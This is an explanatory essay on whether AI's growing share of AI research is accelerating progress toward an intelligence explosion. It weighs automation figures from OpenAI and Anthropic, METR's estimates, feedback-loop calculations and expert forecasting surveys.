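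Regulation could slow automation by creating a legal bottleneck. For example, governments could ban AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed AI to work freely would gain so much. They cite England's attempts to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got the machines out anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up.

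That history is relevant to rules about who may do the work. If one country let AI systems run clinical trials without a professor's approval, others might soon follow. But no change in the law would remove the biological part of the delay.

### From AI research to medicine and materials

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion in software and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. This is compatible with their concession that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r come entirely from AI research, where feedback is unusually quick. An AI system can change training code, test it and learn the same day whether the change helped.

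Even AI research may run short of training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies have found a substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that a computer confirms are right. Nobody knows how widely this will work. In biology, progress may have to depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive.

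A new battery material poses a similar problem. AI might propose a thousand promising compounds in an afternoon, but someone has to make them, and a buyer who needs a battery to last fifteen years will want evidence that it will. Engineers can test this faster by running a battery hot or charging it constantly, but they then need evidence that the faster test predicts ordinary use, and at first they can get that only by waiting.

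If r is 1.39, AI software could become about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. A two-year malaria trial that began on the first day would still have seven months to run. The AI systems might use those months to design a better drug or trial, and over several rounds this could make medical research much faster. But the size of the speedup depends on how much of the waiting in medical research is avoidable, which estimates of r for software don't measure.

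This difference in speed between fields could also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

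## Whether AI research has sped up as it has been automated

If automating research makes it faster, the effect should show up first in AI research, where tests are quick and no regulator has to approve a new training method. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI now does. Both companies report a great deal of automation, but the evidence for faster progress is weaker and more disputed.

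### Extent and effect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates the extent of automation from its effects. Measures of extent include how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research budget is spent on computers instead of people. Measures of effect include how quickly AI improves and how often human reviewers miss errors made by AI. Because of bottlenecks, much of AI research can be automated before AI improves any faster.

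When the paper came out in March, most of the available data came from benchmarks, which mainly tested software engineering and measured little of the rest of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Data on the effects of automation were even scarcer. The companies have since provided some of the missing data on automation itself, but much less on its effects.

### How much of the work AI does

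Code is the easiest thing to count. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to figures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80% of the new code there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, which shows that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

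Producing eight times as many lines of code can speed up research by much less than eight times. Suppose writing code used to take half the time of a typical project, and now takes an eighth as long as it did. The project still takes 56 percent of its original time, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case of it. The Next Web reports that Claude produces so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

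OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more than code. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

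OpenAI's figures suggest the intern needs a fair amount of supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 80 percent of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40 percent of them all without help. These tasks would also take a person a day or less, while the definition of the intern includes tasks of several days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

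The company's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. For every eight hours of human work, agents ran for about 25 hours, up from less than eight before June. These figures measure how much agents are used, not what they achieve, so agent hours count even when several agents fail to fix the same bug.

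OpenAI also sorted what its agents write into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Even so, the small share is consistent with the company's statement that people still choose what to work on.

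### Anthropic's index

Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes Anthropic's attempt to measure the extent of automation with a single number. Its index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

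In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August it led 26 percent, and it led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

The share of tasks above a threshold can rise quickly even when ability rises slowly, so a jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's abilities changed suddenly. If the pass mark is 60 and most of a class scores 58, a little extra revision will get most of them to pass. Similarly, if Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead a quarter of the work.

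IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

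A separate copy of Claude graded how much Claude had done. Using a separate copy prevents some mistakes, but two copies of one model are likely to share a bias, such as a tendency to take an agent's own account of its success at face value. Having human researchers grade a sample of the tasks would help show how large the bias is.

Automation can also change the list of tasks. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. If agents make small experiments so easy that researchers run ten where they used to run one, AI will lead a larger share of the work even if people still do everything they did before. Some of the extra experiments will be useful, but probably fewer than one in ten would have been worth a researcher's own time.

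The index measures how Anthropic uses Claude, whereas automatability depends on whether AI could match human researchers at equal cost. Claude might be able to lead some tasks that staff prefer to keep, and it might lead others that a person could do more cheaply.

### How much faster the research goes

A month before it published the index, Anthropic released a report on the risks from its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products.

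Anthropic has sometimes based judgements of this kind on little data. In February, it had to decide whether its Opus 4.6 model could easily replace entry-level researchers. Its tests no longer helped because the model did too well on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

An outsider can instead look at how fast the models improve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports Epoch's view that the index began rising faster in early 2024. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code, its coding agent, until February 2025, so coding agents can't have started the faster trend. When Todd wrote, AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but he thought the gain was probably too small to have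 sped up progress much.

The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post by the blog's owner, lists Naam's reasons. Naam thinks OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short chunks of research. He also expects each improvement in AI to bring a smaller speedup than the last, and argues that progress needs exponentially more money and computing power. Finally, he saw no sign that progress had begun to accelerate.

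METR's report that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace in a year is evidence against that last point. Noahpinion quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025, and its guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

If this year's pace is twice last year's and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without the additional AI help would have been 1.2 times last year's. That help would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80 percent share, METR's full range for the pace, from 1.3 to 3 times last year's, gives a speedup of between about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

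That fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of the company's research. But Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI help, whereas METR compared it with the pace a year earlier, when the company's researchers already had coding agents.

METR's result is harder to reconcile with Naam's. They may differ partly because METR used Anthropic's internal index, while Epoch's index is public and covers the whole field. A company that starts behind can speed up as it catches up, without changing the frontier. METR also saw data that Naam couldn't, which makes its report better evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Noahpinion points out that deciding how far to believe it takes a lot of guesswork.

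The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer another way to reconcile the findings. According to Noahpinion, they agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. If so, a company's progress can speed up while its budget grows and slow down when the budget stops growing. To tell whether AI could sustain the acceleration without growing budgets, we need to know how much each improvement in AI helps to find the next one.

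### What one more index point has to contribute

The earlier calculations with returns to research effort apply once AI does all the research. In a company where people still do much of the work, better software helps less directly. It makes the AI more capable, which in turn makes the research more productive. The size of that second effect has to be measured, and Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate it.

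They measure capability with Epoch's index. One point is a small gain, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation has three steps.

1. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so has the amount of research effort, counting both people and computing power. This suggests that when software becomes 1 percent more efficient, the company needs 1 percent more research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.
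2. Across past models, a gain of one index point has gone with about 15 percent more computing power in training. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more computing power, so a company can also gain a point by making its software about 15 percent more efficient.
3. After gaining that point, the company needs about 15 percent more research effort to maintain its pace. If the better AI makes research 15 percent more productive, it supplies all of this extra effort, and the company needs no more staff or computers. If it makes research more productive than that, progress accelerates by itself.

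In symbols, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × e × 6.5 > 1

where r is the return to research, e is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more index point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. With r equal to 1, e has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it slowed down experienced programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. To reach 15 percent a point, productivity would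 have had to rise more than ninefold.

The feedback still has an effect. At 9 percent a point, the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Suppose a company hires enough people to make its software eventually 10 percent more efficient than it would have been. The better software helps research enough to add another 5.6 percent, which adds another 3.2 percent, and so on. The additions shrink toward zero, and the total gain is about 23 percent. Hiring therefore has more than twice the effect it would have without feedback, but progress still depends on hiring.

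### How firm the 9 percent is

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points and the fourfold gain are not quite comparable. The survey concerned people's productivity, but research also needs computing power. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of spending stays at a third, making researchers four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, the cube root of 4.

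That would largely explain how AI could write most of Anthropic's code and multiply its engineers' productivity while less than doubling the speed of its research.

Other errors could go the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues take their tripling of software efficiency from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across all stages, and another of a 2.5-fold gain for pretraining at the largest scales. The table shows the loop's strength under each of these assumptions, if research effort triples each year. The loop sustains itself only if its strength is above 1.

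| Rise in research productivity over 16 index points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, as staff reported | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6-fold, allowing for computing costs | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Only the most favourable combination crosses the threshold. Naam says the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, which implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2 if he measures strength the same way. The bottom row is close to that range for the two lower growth rates. So Naam may differ from Cunningham and colleagues mainly over how much to trust engineers' reports of their own productivity.

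The tenfold column may overstate the gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That suggests research effort now grows faster than threefold a year, so some of the tenfold gain would come from companies putting in more effort rather than getting more from each unit of it.

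A more serious weakness is that 9 percent is an average. Suppose AI made research only 1.2 times as productive over the first 10 of the 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last 6. Each of those last points would have raised productivity by about 22 percent, well above the threshold, although the average would still be 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their estimate therefore suggests that AI progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration over the period as a whole, but is weaker evidence about the end of it.

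Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR. In a METR research note, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Spurts, and gains that stay in the laboratory

Even if the loop became strong enough to sustain itself, it might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that depends on two processes, each using half of the computing power, where AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's computing needs to zero would halve the total, but further work on it would achieve nothing because the other process would account for all the remaining use. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a program already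 uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

AI may be especially good at this kind of improvement, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. It takes much longer to find out whether a new model design is better. The result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the easy gains, then slows.

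They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI research could therefore accelerate, along with mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while AI improved much more slowly at jobs where success is hard to measure. An index made of benchmarks might not show the difference, because most benchmarks use problems with checkable answers.

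Computing power could also limit the loop, and OpenAI's account of its summer offers a little evidence that it is scarce. On August 7 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, over concerns about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The following week, researchers used 59 percent less computing power for one kind of training on models of Astra's class, but 17 percent more for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. Researchers evidently had many other experiments they wanted to run, so extra automated researchers might mostly have added to the list.

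Both OpenAI and its critics think such limits matter. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agents, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter constraint. It still believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research.

### Evidence from half-automated laboratories

The figures so far describe companies where people choose the projects and review the code, so we can't tell from them how fast research would go without human involvement. If human review is the bottleneck at Anthropic, the speedup could stay small while AI takes over everything else, then become very large once AI can do the reviewing.

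The LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* makes this point about experiments that people might run in the next year or two, when AI probably won't be able to complete the whole research loop. An experimenter who gives such AI more and more computing power will see diminishing returns, but won't learn whether returns would also diminish for AI that could do the whole loop. This weakens the case for taking comfort in today's modest speedup and makes the expectation of an explosion harder to test in advance.

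The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the change could come quickly. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he recalls that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says it has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because much of it consists of pursuing easy gains with great persistence. The comparison works well for problems like making a program run faster. It works less well for questions that can be answered only by training a large model, because mathematicians don't have to wait months for a computer run to find out whether a proof is right.

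The effect of partial automation is hard to measure because nobody knows how fast research would be going without AI. Researchers who have used coding agents every day for a year can't easily judge how long their work would take without them. Over the same period, companies have also hired more people and bought more computers, and OpenAI has paused some of its training for safety reasons. These changes also affect the pace of research, so anyone who simply compares this year with last year attributes their effects to AI.

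Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure what extra capability adds to productivity. A company could, for instance, give half of its research teams the newest model and the other half the previous one, then compare how much they achieve. This would estimate e without relying on anyone's memory of how they used to work. The company would have to let some of its researchers fall behind for a few months, which may be why none has published such a trial. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. Randomly giving teams different amounts of each would be expensive, so they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as many computers, or both.

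## What forecasters were asked, and what they took the question to mean

Karnofsky's series on the most important century cites surveys in which AI researchers predicted the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Karnofsky says such machines should be enough to cause an explosion in productivity. But he worries that the researchers were picturing something slightly weaker, which could have a far smaller effect.

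Suppose a researcher reads "every task", thinks of her own tasks, such as writing code and reading papers, and answers 2040. If she had thought about surgery and plumbing, she might have said 2080. Her forecast could be right about the machines she had in mind, but anyone who took 2040 as the date when machines could run a drug company would be forty years too early.

### Every task and every occupation

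The research group AI Impacts has run its survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part.

The survey has two versions of the question about human-level AI. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", which means that machines could do the same for every occupation. In both, respondents are told to consider feasibility instead of adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both versions therefore define human-level AI by what machines can do, and both include physical work such as pipetting.

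In 2023 the researchers as a group gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The two dates ought to be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. Both forecast dates had moved closer, but they were still more than half a century apart.

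| Survey round | 50 percent chance that machines can do every task | 50 percent chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that it is still unexplained in the new round. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before people estimated when all occupations would be automated, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of midwives will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

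The people who answer may not be typical either. About 10 percent of those invited replied in 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the opposite concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Neither bias would explain why two versions of a question in the same survey get such different answers.

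### How much the gap shows about the concept

The gap gives the definitional objection some support. If researchers had a clear idea of machines that can do everything, changing "tasks" to "occupations" shouldn't move the date by many decades. Forecasts for "automating science" could be even more sensitive to wording, since people also disagree about which tasks belong to science.

But people can misjudge how long something will take even when they know what it means. A couple renovating a house might say it will be finished by June, then change their answer to October when a friend asks about the wiring, the plastering and the kitchen. They meant the same thing by "finished" both times, but at first they overlooked some of the work. AI researchers may likewise understand "every task" and fail to think of the hardest ones. In that case the milestone is clear enough, and the earlier date is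 too soon.

Forecasters' answers in 2023 also depended on the format of the question. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence would be that likely. They gave the other half a set of years and asked how likely it was by then. The wait for a 50 percent chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Both groups were given the same definition, so its vagueness can't explain the difference. Nobody knows how much of the 69-year gap has a similar cause.

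Some of the gap may also come from how the answers were analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. These judgements matter most for distant dates. Respondents who received fixed years were usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years ahead. For them, the date depends on how the fitted curve continues after their last answer.

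Questions about the present better test whether people understand a term the same way. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, says 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, while 19.4 percent thought it was three to five years away. About a quarter thought AI could already speed up its own research and development by helping to build better versions of itself, while 35 percent expected that to take between three and twenty-five years.

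These researchers disagree about systems that already exist, so many of them are probably applying the words differently. The poll is small and "a wide range" is an especially loose phrase, so the results are weak evidence of how people would answer a more carefully worded question.

Careful questions don't guarantee agreement, though. The Millennium Prize problems in mathematics are exactly stated. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to solve one of them by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81 percent, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. They knew what would count as a solution but disagreed about whether AI would find one. So a wide spread of dates for automated science doesn't by itself show that the phrase "automated science"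 is vague.

The institute also misinterpreted the answers to one of its own questions at first. It described a scenario of rapid AI progress and asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 percent if they expected 23 of every 100 colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after criticism, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

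### What AI researchers expect after the milestone

Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The medians were the same in 2016.

So the typical researcher accepted the predictive objection for the first two years but not for the first thirty. That is reasonable if one thinks bottlenecks delay acceleration without preventing it. Two years is only long enough for one malaria trial, while thirty leaves time to run many rounds of trials and build new factories.

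The researchers were more divided about a faster feedback loop. Grace and colleagues asked them to assess the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The word "could" makes this answer hard to interpret, because someone might think such an acceleration possible but unlikely.

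Karnofsky's worry also applies to these answers. Someone who pictures a machine that can do almost every task but can't run a laboratory has good reason to say 20 percent. They might give a much higher figure after thinking through what "every task" implies.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually develop AI autonomously. They disagreed about what would happen after that, though 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

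### Growth forecasts for a stated capability

A forecaster who expects 2.5 percent growth in 2050 might think that AI will disappoint, or that it will be extremely capable but growth will stay ordinary. Only the second view involves the predictive objection. Survey designers can tell the two views apart only if they specify what AI can do before asking about growth.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and most of the experts earned $100 an hour.

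Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student. In the moderate scenario, automated laboratories can quickly improve solar cells. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, it can do years of research in months or days, and its robots can help in any home or factory.

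Karger and colleagues told respondents that these scenarios describe capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table shows median forecasts of average annual US GDP growth over five years. "Overall" means the forecast that takes every scenario into account.

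| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

At 3.5 percent growth, an economy doubles in about twenty years, and at 5.3 percent in about thirteen. In Karnofsky's explosion, the economy doubles every year. By that standard, the median respondent in every group, including the group that works on AI, accepts the predictive objection.

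On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, including only 14 percent for rapid. They still expected ordinary growth overall, citing slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

The rapid scenario also helps show what economists doubt, provided they take it literally. In that scenario, AI can reduce years of research to months, which removes much of the waiting in research. An economist who accepts this and still predicts 3.5 percent must think that people will be slow to use such AI, or that faster research adds little to output. But an economist who thinks no AI could shorten a two-year trial to a month might quietly imagine a more believable scenario instead. Karnofsky worried that researchers who read "every task" had done the same.

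The medians also don't show that the forecasters were very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent, and the typical AI expert's from 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Some experts expected growth well above 10 percent. Karger and colleagues capped the values at 10 percent when they pooled the answers, to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the measures of disagreement. The pooled figures therefore can't show what probability the experts gave to growth of 30 or 100 percent.

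Karger and colleagues also tested an earlier argument that economic forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. They found that experts disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights their finding that only 5.2 percent of the variance comes from disagreement about capabilities.

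This figure probably understates how much capabilities matter. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. One economist may assume that AI stays at its 2030 level, while another assumes that it improves for twenty more years. They disagree about capabilities, but the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economic effects.

In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which GDP growth rises to 15 percent a year by 2030. In that scenario AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, whereas the survey specifies only what AI can do. This difference between deployment and capability may explain part of the gap between the scenario's 15 percent and the surveyed economists' 3.3 percent.

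The survey shows how widely experts accept the predictive objection, but it is weak evidence that the objection is correct. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. Most of the superforecasters earned their title by predicting geopolitical events, and nobody has a record of predicting growth in an economy with automated researchers, because no such economy has existed. The economists are also relying on a history of slow adoption that defenders of the growth forecast think AI will break with.

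### Separate forecasts of the milestone and the speed-up

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a given ability and how quickly it will improve afterwards. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is close to Cotra's parity but covers only coding. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project calls the period between the two milestones "takeoff".

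*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder will arrive when engineers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation does not estimate how fast AI research will go once the Automated Coder exists.

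*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adjusts the project's takeoff forecast separately. It adds the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. One of the three forecasters also allows for sequential steps in AI research that the model omits, and gives a 25 percent chance that they would stretch takeoff to at least six months. He separately adjusts toward a faster takeoff because the model omits the possibility that AI will speed up research on computer hardware.

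Bottlenecks can also delay the Automated Coder itself. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, thinks a shortage of data would probably push it back a little. Someone who thinks data will be a serious problem can therefore dispute the date. Concerns about training time are a reason to expect a slower takeoff, even if the date is right.

The two forecasts aren't completely independent, because AI can speed up research before it takes it over. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, Lifland moved his median for AI that can take over AI research earlier, from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi.

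Until the summer of 2026, even this team hadn't settled whether it was predicting when the milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says all the forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Laws that slow AI development therefore no longer affect the team's dates, though they could still delay the actual arrival of the Automated Coder.

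A forecaster can also estimate adoption separately. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50 percent chance of it by 2034. It defines the "diffusion gap" as the additional time until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 50 percent chance that this takes less than ten years. Someone who expects hospitals and law firms to take thirty years to adopt AI can reject the ten-year estimate and still accept the 2034 one.
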